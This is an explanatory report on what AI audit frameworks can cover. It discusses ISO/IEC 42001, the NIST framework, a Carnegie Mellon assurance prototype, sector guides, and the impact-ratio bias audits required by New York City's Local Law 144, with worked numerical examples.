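# What AI Audit Frameworks Can and Cannot Cover, by Type of System and Stage of Life

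## What an AI audit framework is and when it applies

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of an organisation that builds or uses one, against criteria fixed beforehand. An AI audit framework is the procedure for carrying out the audit, including what to examine, which criteria to apply, what evidence to collect and how to report the result. Lawmakers, standards bodies, accounting firms and university groups have all written such frameworks, but for different purposes. One may be written for a program that scores job applicants, another for a company with several hundred models in use. Much of the work has also yet to be put into practice. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents for audits of how AI systems fit together with other components and their surroundings, and kept 58. Nearly two-thirds of those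 proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one.

The word "audit" came to AI from several older practices, three of which Mökander (2023) traces in *Auditing of AI*. Modern financial auditing began with Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required directors to give investors audited statements. Safety auditing grew out of dangerous nineteenth-century workplaces. The third practice is the "audit study", a type of field experiment in the social sciences. In a well-known case from 2004, researchers answered job advertisements with similar made-up résumés, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with black-sounding ones. Companies hire financial auditors to reassure investors, whereas the social scientists wanted to expose discrimination and did not ask the employers first. People who audit AI still differ in this way, so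 readers learn very little from being told only that a system "has had an audit".

### The parts of an audit

Outside AI, many auditors use the definition in ISO 9000, the quality-management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines an audit as a documented, independent process of gathering objective evidence and determining how far the object examined meets the audit criteria. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces this definition. An audit in this sense has five parts: an object, criteria, evidence, an auditor and a conclusion.

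According to Mökander, the object of an audit can be a person, an organisation, a technical system or any mixture of them. An audit of a hiring product could examine the trained model, the application around it, one employer's use of it, or the vendor's quality management. A finding about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

Criteria can come from published standards, an organisation's own policies or the law, according to ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, also require that a criterion let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence he or she can get. "The tool is fair" does not meet this requirement, but "The vendor has disclosed each group's selection rate relative to the most favoured group's" does, whether or not that comparison is a good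 measure of fairness.

According to ERA's *Audit evidence* entry, evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that are relevant to the criteria and verifiable. An auditor can produce evidence by testing the model or can check tests that the company has run. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out such audits, build their procedure on checking the company's tests, because auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the independence to judge them. They concede that having auditors run the tests guards better against rubber-stamping.

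The auditor may belong to the organisation being audited, provided they are not responsible for the object of the audit. ISO calls this a first-party audit. Customers carry out second-party audits on their suppliers, and certifiers and regulators carry out third-party audits.

Unlike a risk assessment, which can end in an open list of worries, an audit must also reach a conclusion. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the accounting profession's international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, distinguishes two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner gives an opinion on the subject, while with limited assurance, the practitioner reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. If an AI audit report does not state its level, readers will probably assume reasonable assurance, the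 stronger of the two.

Mökander mainly distinguishes audits by what they examine. A technology audit examines what a model or system does, typically by feeding it inputs and studying the outputs, and an outsider can often do this without the provider's consent. A process audit examines how an organisation builds and manages AI: how it trains staff, assembles data, tests before release and monitors afterwards. A technology audit can catch a discriminatory pattern, but a process audit is more likely to find its source, and Mökander wants auditors to combine them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) examine both process and system behaviour in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They acknowledge that they rely on the widely accepted premise that good process shapes how a system behaves, and that establishing this rigorously would take long studies across many domains. Until someone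 does those studies, a clean process audit on its own gives only indirect evidence about the system.

### Assurance, conformity assessment and benchmarks

Authors use "audit" and "assurance" in conflicting ways. In their assurance framework from Carnegie Mellon University, Kim and colleagues say that audits examine outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find problems, while assurance also covers the process, continues through the system's whole life and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that other researchers call all of this auditing. In accounting, the IAASB defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers evidence and states a conclusion so that people other than the responsible party can have more confidence in the subject. An audit of company accounts is one example, but consulting work doesn't qualify. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests that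 "evaluation" or "assurance" is the better word when a product team checks its own system, because the team isn't independent. "Assurance" can therefore mean something broader than an audit or a less independent check. From here on, this report uses the word as Kim and colleagues do.

A conformity assessment is a legal procedure, which *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system (roughly, one that the Act subjects to stricter duties because of its use) meets the Act's requirements. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that the Act allows either internal control by the provider or assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the job. Internal control counts as an audit only if the people checking the system are not the people responsible for it, though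 some scholars would count every conformity assessment as an audit.

A benchmark test measures a system's performance on a set of tasks using a scoring rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between evaluation, which measures or characterises a system, verification, which confirms a particular claim, and an audit, which is a systematic assessment by a qualified party that gives assurance that claims are accurate or that standards are being met. A benchmark might show that a model answers 92% of medical questions correctly, but deciding whether that is enough, for which patients and with what kinds of error among the other 8%, requires criteria that the benchmark does not contain.

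### Legal scope and applicability

Legal scope is the set of systems and actors that a law or standard covers, and lawmakers decide it. A framework is applicable if, used on a given system at a given time, it can support the conclusion that people want from it. This depends on facts about the system and its records, so a system can be in legal scope when the framework isn't applicable to it, or the reverse. Such mismatches are more common than one might expect.

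An audit framework can apply to a system before there is enough data to draw a conclusion from the audit. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, for example, requires bias audits of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. Each audit must at least compare outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity. Suppose a small firm has just started using such a tool, and it has selected 6 of 10 male applicants and 2 of 4 female applicants. The women's selection rate is 0.5 and the men's is 0.6, a ratio of 0.83. If the tool had rejected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.42. The law covers this firm, but a ratio that a single decision can halve cannot support a conclusion about bias. Pooling records from other employers would make the ratio more stable but less informative about this firm.

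A letting agency might run a similar model over thousands of prospective tenants and record their sex and ethnicity. An auditor could compute the same ratios quickly and with much less noise, but Local Law 144 would not apply to the agency because letting a flat is not an employment decision.

A system's legal classification can change even if the system doesn't. Under the EU AI Act, whether certain systems are high-risk depends on the term "safety component", which a 2026 amendment redefined. According to the amending text on EUR-Lex, the old wording risked making the high-risk class broader than the risks justified. Under the new wording, which appears in the EU AI Act's *AI Act Documents*, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to health and safety. A component whose failure would endanger people or property also still counts. For some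 providers, the new definition changes the paperwork but not the system to be tested.

### Four conditions for applicability

The following conditions are a working test of whether a framework can be effective for a particular system. No law or standard lists them in this form.

1. The auditor can draw a boundary round the object.
2. The criteria fit that object.
3. The evidence exists, and the auditor can get it at that point in the system's life.
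4. The conclusion will still hold when somebody relies on it.

The first three have a precedent in ISAE 3000. Before accepting an engagement, the practitioner must establish that the subject matter is appropriate, that the criteria are suitable (relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable) and that the necessary evidence is likely to be available. If any of these conditions is not met and cannot be fixed, the practitioner must decline the assurance engagement unless the law requires it. In that case, the report may not claim to follow the standard. ISO's guidelines also put a feasibility check before the auditor's preparation.

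It is hard to decide how much of an AI system an audit should cover. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recruitment system that assesses applications and interview recordings. An audit could cover the trained model, the training data, the servers, the cameras that record the interviews and the personnel department's rules for acting on the system's assessments. It could also cover outside contractors and third-party software libraries. Auditors have to stop somewhere, and they may be tempted to stop where measurement is easy. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

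Davis and colleagues take a rule from aviation, where auditors test evidence at the same level as the requirement, so a fault that arises from the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. If the requirement concerns who gets hired, and recruiters regularly override the system's score, then testing only the score is testing at the wrong level. Audit criteria can also conflict. Ema and colleagues observe that the two main technical measures of fairness, one for individuals and one for groups, are not designed to be satisfied at the same time, so somebody has to choose between them before the audit starts.

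The third condition depends on auditability, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines as the capacity of a system, and of the processes behind it, to undergo independent assessment. The paper distinguishes this from transparency (whether information about the system is available) and explainability (whether people can understand its workings). An auditor is better off with a firm that keeps good logs, data records and test results for a model nobody can fully explain than with one that uses a simple formula but has no record of which version rejected whom. The available evidence also depends on timing, because before release there are no real applicants and so no real outcomes. Some evidence may never arrive in a usable form. Diakopoulos mentions effects on society that become visible only over a long period, which makes them hard to audit.

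The fourth condition has no direct counterpart among ISAE 3000's preconditions. A financial audit covers past transactions, which don't change, but people read an AI audit as a statement about the system they are about to use. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a leading general-purpose system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to attach explicit assumptions to each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically when an assumption fails. New York's law accepts a bias audit up to a year old. That may be reasonable for a scoring model that nobody retrains and whose applicants stay much the same. If the vendor retrains the model every month, however, the audited version will be replaced long before the audit expires.

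### One hiring tool, four categories

The labels "predictive", "generative", "embedded" and "high-risk" can all apply to the same AI system, such as a more elaborate version of the hiring tool that Ema and colleagues discuss. The first two labels describe output. A predictive system produces a score, class, ranking or forecast for a defined task, while a generative system produces open-ended content such as text, images or code. "Embedded" means that the system is a component of a physical product or a larger system, and "high-risk" describes a legal consequence.

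| Category | What the tool does to belong there | What an auditor would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Gives each applicant a score | Selection rates by group, accuracy of the score |
| Generative | Writes a summary of the interview for the recruiter | Invented or missing statements, differences in tone between groups |
| Embedded | Runs inside an interview booth with its own camera and microphone | Whether bad light or sound shifts the score |
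| High-risk | Serves recruitment in the EU | The documents, logs and risk management that the AI Act demands |

An auditor who tests only the score has covered only the first row. If recruiters skim past the score and read the summary, the audit has missed most of the tool's influence on hiring. One label can also stop applying while the others still do. If the same software ran on an applicant's laptop instead of in the booth, the camera problem would change, but the legal duties would remain.

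### Development, deployment and post-deployment

Development covers planning, data collection, training and testing, up to release. Deployment means putting the system to work in a particular setting, which includes connecting it to other software, preparing staff and approving it to go live. Post-deployment covers everything afterwards, from operation, monitoring and updates to retirement.

What an auditor can learn differs from stage to stage. Diakopoulos divides the timeline only into before and after deployment, and notes that early audits rely on tests that imitate expected use, while later ones examine what the system has done, whether in response to an incident, at intervals or continuously. Deployment deserves its own stage because it often involves two parties. The provider develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer uses it in its own work. A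 vendor's hiring tool may already have been deployed for two years when a new employer starts using it, with applicants unlike any it has scored before.

In the life cycle that Ema and colleagues describe, a change of function can also send a system back through planning, development and testing. This happens often, because models lose accuracy as the data shift. EU law attaches consequences to a "substantial modification", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as a change after release that the provider did not foresee in the first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes that don't meet this definition may still be large enough to invalidate a test result. An auditor may well find a vendor using one version to score applicants while testing a second and planning a third, and will have to record which version the report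 covers.

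## Frameworks written for every kind of AI system

An auditor who examines an organisation instead of a model does not have to identify the right version of the software. Two prominent general frameworks support this kind of audit: ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their publishers present both as suitable for any organisation, whatever kind of AI it builds or uses.

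### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a standard for management systems, which are the policies, objectives and routines an organisation uses to run part of its business. According to ISO (2023), it suits organisations of any size and in any industry, including those that only use AI. The organisation sets policies and objectives for its AI, carries them out, checks the results and corrects problems, a cycle known as Plan-Do-Check-Act. ISO describes this as a way of managing AI across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

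The standard gives organisations some choice in how they apply it. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that an organisation must follow the main clauses to be certified, but one of these clauses requires it to determine the scope of its own management system. *ISO Fact Sheet 2 Applicability*, from New Zealand's innovation agency, Callaghan Innovation, adds that some small or low-risk systems may be exempt from certain requirements if the organisation can justify it. An employer who buys a hiring tool from a certified vendor should therefore check that the certificate's scope includes the tool.

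NIST published version 1.0 of its framework in 2023. In the abstract, NIST's Elham Tabassi describes it as voluntary, independent of sector and "use-case agnostic". Its four functions are Govern, which covers policies and responsibilities; Map, which identifies risks; Measure, which analyses and tracks them; and Manage, which sets priorities and allocates resources. The aims listed in NIST's *Appendix D* include being "universally applicable to any AI technology" and offering a catalogue of outcomes instead of uniform requirements. NIST is preparing a revised version, and in July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Because the text is changing, auditors should record which edition they used.

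ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, so an auditor can compare the evidence with each one and report where the organisation falls short. NIST's catalogue has no pass mark, so somebody has to decide which outcomes matter for the organisation and what would count as achieving them. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, think one could call NIST's assessment guide a form of audit, but that seems right only once somebody has set those criteria.

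### What an audit of the organisation leaves out

A standard that covers both a hospital's scan reader and a shop's chatbot cannot set an error rate that makes sense for either. It can require the organisation to set its own targets and check whether it meets them. Suppose a vendor of hiring tools decides to accept any ratio above 0.5 between groups' selection rates, tests its model every month and files the results. An auditor of the management system may find everything in order while the model selects women at 0.6 times the rate of men. An employer would be wrong to treat this correct finding about the vendor's routines as a finding about the model.

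The usual reply is that processes shape results. A vendor that checks its data, tests before release and follows up on complaints should generally produce better models than one that doesn't. The same routines will also shape the models it builds next year, so a finding about how it approves retrained models can stay relevant longer than a test of any one version. A company with several hundred models may also be unable to afford a separate audit of each.

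This is a good reason to expect fewer faults across all of a vendor's models, but a much weaker reason to trust any one of them. Kim and colleagues, who rely on the same premise, call process and outcomes "complementary but incomplete signals". They have also tried their framework on real systems, which makes it a useful test of how widely one general procedure can apply.

### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

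Kim and colleagues want outside assessors to use the same materials across many kinds of AI system and organisation. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, their assessor assesses one system at a time. The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and the communities the system affects.

A responsibility matrix maps these roles to the stages of the system's life, from "value proposition" (what problem the system should solve, and whether AI is worth using for it) to monitoring. Each cell shows how much responsibility a role had at that stage. Kim and colleagues leave the cells of their template empty because the answers vary between systems. The completed matrix helps the assessor decide whom to question most on each topic. Developers, for example, usually get more questions about statistical modelling than leaders.

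The assessor then interviews these people about what they were responsible for at each stage and which tools or procedures they used, and collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor uses this evidence to fill in a maturity matrix with 41 subcategories, such as technical feasibility, data sharing and guidance for end users. Each subcategory gets one rating for process, based on the interviews, and one for outcomes, based on the collected material. The possible ratings are Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading.

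In the row on monitoring, a team that has never thought about monitoring is Lagging on process, and a team without a working monitoring system is Lagging on outcomes. A team with an excellent plan that nobody has carried out would do well on process and badly on outcomes. "Outcome" in this row still refers to the organisation's controls, since it depends on whether a monitoring system exists. Other rows come closer to measuring what the AI system achieves. Under organisational feasibility, for example, the outcome is Lagging if the old way of working was better in every relevant respect.

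From these ratings the assessor gives each stage, and the system as a whole, one of four grades:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to carry out the evaluation.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline industry expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but evidence that it follows best practice is lacking.
4. The system meets best practice and state-of-the-art standards.

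The weakest subcategory decides the overall grade. A system with 40 Industry-Leading subcategories and one Lagging one gets a 2. If the assessor cannot rate a subcategory for lack of access, the system gets a 1. A vendor therefore cannot offset one bad stage with several good ones, as it could if the grade were an average. But a 2 might mean a single gap in the documentation or failures almost everywhere, so readers also need the detailed ratings.

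### Two pilots and six experts

Kim and colleagues ran two pilots, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first concerned a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already decommissioned. They interviewed four people: a leader, a designer and two developers, one of whom also worked on deployment. The second concerned a tool, still in testing, to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed seven people: a leader, three end users, and three staff who each worked as designer, developer and deployer. They did not interview anyone from the affected communities in either pilot.

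The interviews did turn up serious problems. Leaders at the private firm had pushed for the document tagger to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The team had not adequately consulted the people whose work the tool was meant to support, and the designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". It was poorly received in testing, and the firm never deployed it. At the housing agency, an end user wanted concrete information about the model's downstream effects on people and had no way to get it.

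The document tagger shows how a poor process can lead to a poor result, but it is weak evidence that this happens generally. The researchers already knew that the firm had abandoned the tool, and one can find faults in the history of almost any abandoned project. To learn whether those faults predict failure, researchers would also have to check how many successful tools had an equally muddled start.

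The team used interviews from the first pilot to help design the maturity matrix and then applied the matrix to the same tool, so that pilot was not an independent test either. The team collected no information on outcomes in either pilot, such as the data used, the model's recorded performance or the documentation, so half of the matrix went largely untested. Kim and colleagues report no final grade for either system, but both would probably have received a 1 on a strict reading of their rules.

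Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. Three came from large financial services companies, two were lawyers in the car industry and one was a director at a non-profit. Each watched a presentation of about ten minutes and then discussed the framework. Most found it comprehensive and expected it to be easy to learn, but none had used it. The experts were a convenience sample, found through professional contacts and referrals, and may lean towards people who like the idea of outside assurance, although one of the lawyers could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third party. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the Carnegie Mellon centre that helped fund the work.

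Kim and colleagues describe all this as exploratory. To establish that the framework is effective, they would want a randomised study over several years. It would compare the systems of organisations that act on the recommendations with those of organisations that use other methods.

### Where the prototype fits badly

The experts' reservations concern particular kinds of system, which makes them more informative than their approval. The director from the non-profit considered the framework less applicable to general-purpose AI, probably because the assessor begins by asking what problem the system should solve and whether AI solves it better than the existing method. These questions can be answered for a document tagger, but a model that thousands of companies build into their own products has no single purpose to assess. This is partly why some researchers audit such systems at three levels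 (provider, model and application).

A company that uses somebody else's model has usually not designed it or collected its training data, so three experts suggested adding an "integrator" role and skipping or replacing some stages. The grading rules would also have to change, because a company that cannot show an assessor its supplier's data records would currently get a 1 overall, however carefully it had tested the model for its own purposes.

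A former director at a financial services company objected several times that the framework was too high-level. Words such as "harm" and "data" can mean different things in finance and healthcare, which makes it harder for assessors to apply the same rubric consistently. In the pilots, an end user at the housing agency also struggled with the language of the questions and thought that people in need of housing might not understand them at all. This is a problem because affected communities are one of the framework's six roles.

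If resources are short, Kim and colleagues recommend assurance early in a system's life, especially at the value proposition stage. Problems are usually cheaper to fix then, and the people who made the decisions are still around to explain them. Both pilot teams had changed over time, and the housing tool was on its third team. Questioning the case for the document tagger at the start might well have saved the firm the cost of building it. But at that point there is no model to test, so an assessor can review little besides plans. The advice is useful to a company deciding whether to build a system, but much less useful to an employer who wants to know whether a finished one treats applicants fairly.

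### How many frameworks explain how to adapt them?

General frameworks were already difficult to fit to particular cases before ISO/IEC 42001. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied 16 risk assessment frameworks collected in November 2022 from governments, companies and other organisations. Eleven were for general use, including NIST's, which was then still a draft.

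Seven of the 16 frameworks named no stages of an AI system's life. Of the other nine, six covered the whole life cycle and three concentrated on planning and design. Only one, a toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, organised its assessment by life-cycle stage, although a Dutch government framework did something similar with three broad phases. Xia and colleagues concluded that the frameworks lacked clear guidance on adapting them to different organisations, sectors or regions, but did not count how many offered some such guidance.

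They also noted that all 13 frameworks with a step-by-step procedure relied on questionnaires or checklists, and warned that the results could reflect the assessor's biases. Better advice on adaptation would not remove this risk, and might increase it by giving the assessor more to decide.

These figures describe the field before ISO/IEC 42001 and the final NIST framework appeared, and nobody seems to have repeated the count since. A newer, related review by Kuehnert, Kim and others (2025), which Kim and colleagues cite, found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. An organisation choosing between general frameworks will therefore often have little information beyond the publisher's own description.

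### One adaptable framework or separate guides

NIST adapts its framework through profiles. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* describes a use-case profile as an implementation of the four functions for a specific setting or application. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, examples include hiring and fair housing, and NIST prescribes no template. Profiles preserve a common vocabulary across sectors, but whoever writes the profile must make the hard decisions. Two employers could write hiring profiles with different limits for the selection ratio, and both could truthfully claim to follow NIST.

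Official profiles could reduce this variation, but they take time to write. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), now the US government's term for AI, still listed its critical infrastructure profile as a concept note in September 2026.

Kim and colleagues also favour one adaptable framework, but they would have trained assessors adapt it, for example by rewording questions for non-technical staff or tightening the definition of a role. This approach relies heavily on the assessor's skill. Three of their six experts warned of errors from causes such as inconsistent judgement between assessors. Three also thought that companies would be more willing to take part if the process were specific to their domain.

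The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has instead written separate guides for different roles. In June 2026 it released *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, for auditors of companies that build AI applications, and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, for auditors of companies that use AI services. Both guides list the same controls in the same words but give auditors different steps.

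| Control | Steps for a company that builds AI applications | Steps for a company that uses AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment at least once a year | Obtain assurance reports and check whether they covered AI-specific risks | Confirm that the company does not rely solely on its providers' audits |
| Security boundaries for AI agents, which can take actions by themselves | Verify that the company has defined the agents' roles and permitted actions | Check the company's policy on agents, its staff training and its monitoring of their use |
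| Secure software development | Check that developers analyse AI-specific threats, such as leaks of data through a model's output | Find out whether the company builds anything itself, then check how it reviews changes by its vendors |

These guides handle bought-in models better than the Carnegie Mellon prototype does. The customer's auditor examines how the customer checks its suppliers and configures their products, which the customer controls, although suppliers still have to provide some evidence. Because the guides concentrate on generative AI and on security, they would be of little help with a hiring score. A company that builds a staff chatbot on a supplier's model would need both.

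Dividing the work by role also does little to determine how well a particular system must perform. One control requires companies to filter unwanted outputs in line with their own policies and the law. An auditor can confirm that the filter exists and that somebody has tested it, but the company largely decides how many bad outputs are too many, much as the hiring vendor did with its ratio of 0.5.

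Sector guides are written with more knowledge of what the systems do and what harm a failure would cause. The US regulator of national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued a framework for its examiners in November 2026 that covers uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by consequences, the system's freedom to act and human oversight, and gives less weight to technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore pose a greater risk than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents. A generic questionnaire could miss this if it gave more weight to the model's complexity.

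Even within banking, the OCC applies its model risk principles to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and its new framework mainly to AI that is. The new framework has no pass mark. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework supplements existing practices and sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

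Brand and colleagues argue for a separate public-sector framework for the national institutions that audit government spending. They decided against using the European Data Protection Board's audit guidelines as a model because the board had not written them for public bodies, which may have to follow extra rules on buying and using AI. They also want auditors to distinguish between systems that an agency bought and those it developed itself. Their framework covers AI in general and generative AI separately, but they expect that auditors may still have to adjust it to each country's law.

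Specialised guides reduce how much an auditor has to adapt, but they also create more boundaries between guides. A bank might have a credit-scoring model, a customer chatbot and an agent that starts payments. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could cover the routines that all three share, model risk reviewers could cover the scoring model, and examiners could use the OCC's new framework for the chatbot and the agent. If the bank then has a language model write the letters that explain each credit refusal, the scoring model's reviewers may leave the letters to the examiners of generative AI, who may assume that the letters belong with the scoring model. Somebody at the bank has to assign the letters to one of the two groups before either starts its review.

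## Predictive systems

The credit-scoring model is the easiest of the bank's three systems to audit. Its only task is to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, so the auditor knows what counts as a mistake. Its output is a number, so the auditor can count how many people in each group score above the lender's cut-off. After a year or two, the bank also knows which borrowers repaid and can compare this with the scores. Hiring scores, fraud flags and forecasts of hospital readmissions mostly share these features.

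Predictive systems are the best fit for a technology audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare a hiring algorithm with a hiring department. To test the department, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved, give them a set of applications and hope they decide as they normally would. They could easily be on their best behaviour during the test. With an algorithm, the auditor can submit thousands of applications, change one detail at a time and see the outputs that real applicants would get from that version of the algorithm. This is called "black-box" access, because the auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but not the model's workings. Cen and Alur consider it the minimum for a meaningful audit. Access to the training data or procedure alone would not be enough, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave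 differently.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all scored between 2018 and 2022 by pymetrics, a vendor whose models assess how applicants play online games. The models always give the same output for the same input, so the researchers could run every applicant through every model, including those for jobs the person had never applied for. Nobody could do this with the human recruiters of 156 companies. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model, although many had received none for the jobs they did apply for.

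New York City's Local Law 144 requires a much simpler test, a statistical bias audit, so it is a good case for studying how much such an audit can establish even when the system is well suited to it.

### What Local Law 144 covers

The law applies to a computational process that "issues simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" (quoted by Lam and colleagues). The process must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and it must substantially assist or replace human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows several of these terms.

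Under the rule, "simplified output" means a prediction or a classification. Examples include a rating of someone's technical skills, a tag based on keywords in a CV and a ranking of cover letters. A computer must also have helped choose the inputs and their weights, so a points system that a manager wrote by hand does not count.

A tool "substantially assists" a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The law therefore covers an employer that gives a score 40% of the weight, the CV 30% and the interview 30%. If the employer instead weights all three equally and does not use the score to overrule other conclusions, the law no longer applies, even though the score's weight has fallen only from 40% to a third.

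The law also does not cover what happens before someone applies. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, confirms that employers need no bias audit for a tool that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply. Such a tool could invite mostly men, and the audit of the next tool would start with the resulting pool of applicants.

### The impact ratio

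For tools that select or classify applicants, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the number selected divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio compares this with the most successful group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

The rule also requires ratios for combined categories, such as Hispanic women. The example below uses three groups. DCWP's sample tables have only two sex categories, but small groups are common in its race tables.

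| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Ratio after one more selection in the third group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Women | 300 | 66 | 22% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Third group | 12 | 3 | 25% | 0.83 | 1.00 |

With one more selection, the third group's rate rises to 4 in 12, or 33%, which is now the highest. Every ratio in the table changes, even though the tool selects the same men and women as before.

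The extra selection also weakens the evidence. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.8 can point to adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues, who follow the commission's guidance, also require a statistically significant difference from the highest group. They measure this with

z = (difference between the two selection rates) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

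where p is the selection rate of the two groups combined and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. A z of 1.96 or more, ignoring its sign, counts as significant. Between men and women in the example, z is about 2.4, so the tool has an adverse impact on women. After the extra selection, the test compares women with a group of 12 people, and z drops to about 0.9. The women's ratio has got worse, but an auditor who applied the test mechanically would no longer report adverse impact. A sensible auditor would keep comparing women with men as well.

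DCWP's rule partly addresses this by letting an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must justify the exclusion and still give the group's size and selection rate. The 12 people are 1.7% of the 712 applicants, so the auditor could exclude them. Men would then have a ratio of 1.00 and women 0.73, however many of the 12 the tool selected.

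In the first of DCWP's sample audits, only Native American women have an impact ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. The tool selected 7 of the 17 in the sample, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. They make up 0.7% of the sample, a small enough share that an auditor could leave out the one result that might have worried a reader. Seventeen people are too few to show whether the tool is biased against Native American women.

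Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want New York City to abolish the 2% rule. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits. They note that several groups make up less than 2% of the city's population, including Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and, once the data are split by sex, people of two or more races. Their objection is strongest for large datasets. The rule lets an auditor with 100,000 records leave out a group of 1,900 people, which is enough for a reliable selection rate. But in DCWP's second sample audit, which has 168 records, the auditor has to keep groups of four, one of which ties for the highest rate in the table. A minimum headcount and a margin of error for each ratio would address both problems better than a percentage does.

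The law also sets no minimum ratio, so a table of ratios alone is closer to a measurement than to an audit. According to DCWP, the law does not require employers to do anything in particular about a bad result, although anti-discrimination law still applies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a state audit that found enforcement of the audit duty "ineffective".

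Lam and colleagues add their own criteria when they audit under this law. A company must justify what it counts as a positive outcome, since a ratio based on interviews may differ from one based on job offers. It must also put somebody in charge of bias risks and carry out a risk assessment. These criteria make it harder to calculate the ratio carelessly, but the main ones set no minimum ratio either.

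### Scores and the median

Some tools score every applicant and leave the cutoff to the employer. For these, the rule replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. A group's impact ratio is then its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

Consider two groups of ten applicants. Five people in each group score above the median:

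| Group | Scores above the median |
|---|---|
| A | 98, 96, 94, 62, 60 |
| B | 72, 70, 68, 66, 64 |

Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews the top three, all three come from group A. If it interviews the top eight, five come from group B and three from group A, which gives group A a ratio of 0.6. The same scores can therefore favour either group, depending on how many candidates the employer interviews. In this example, they favour neither group at the median, which corresponds to selecting the top ten.

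Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, then at the London company Holistic AI, made this criticism in *Local Law 144* (2023). They observe that a score treats two groups equally at every cut-off only if its whole distribution is the same for both, whereas the city's metric compares them at only one point. In one of their examples, both groups' scores follow bell curves centred on 50, with standard deviations of 2 and 18. A cut-off at 60 would select about 29% of the group with the wider spread and almost nobody from the other. The city's ratio would still be 1.0, as would the ratio of mean scores proposed in an earlier draft of the rule.

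They also tested data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and selected people who scored at least 50 out of 100. They checked each model for gender and ethnicity. In four of the 20 combinations, the ratio at the median and the ratio at the company's real cut-off fell on opposite sides of 0.8 for at least one group.

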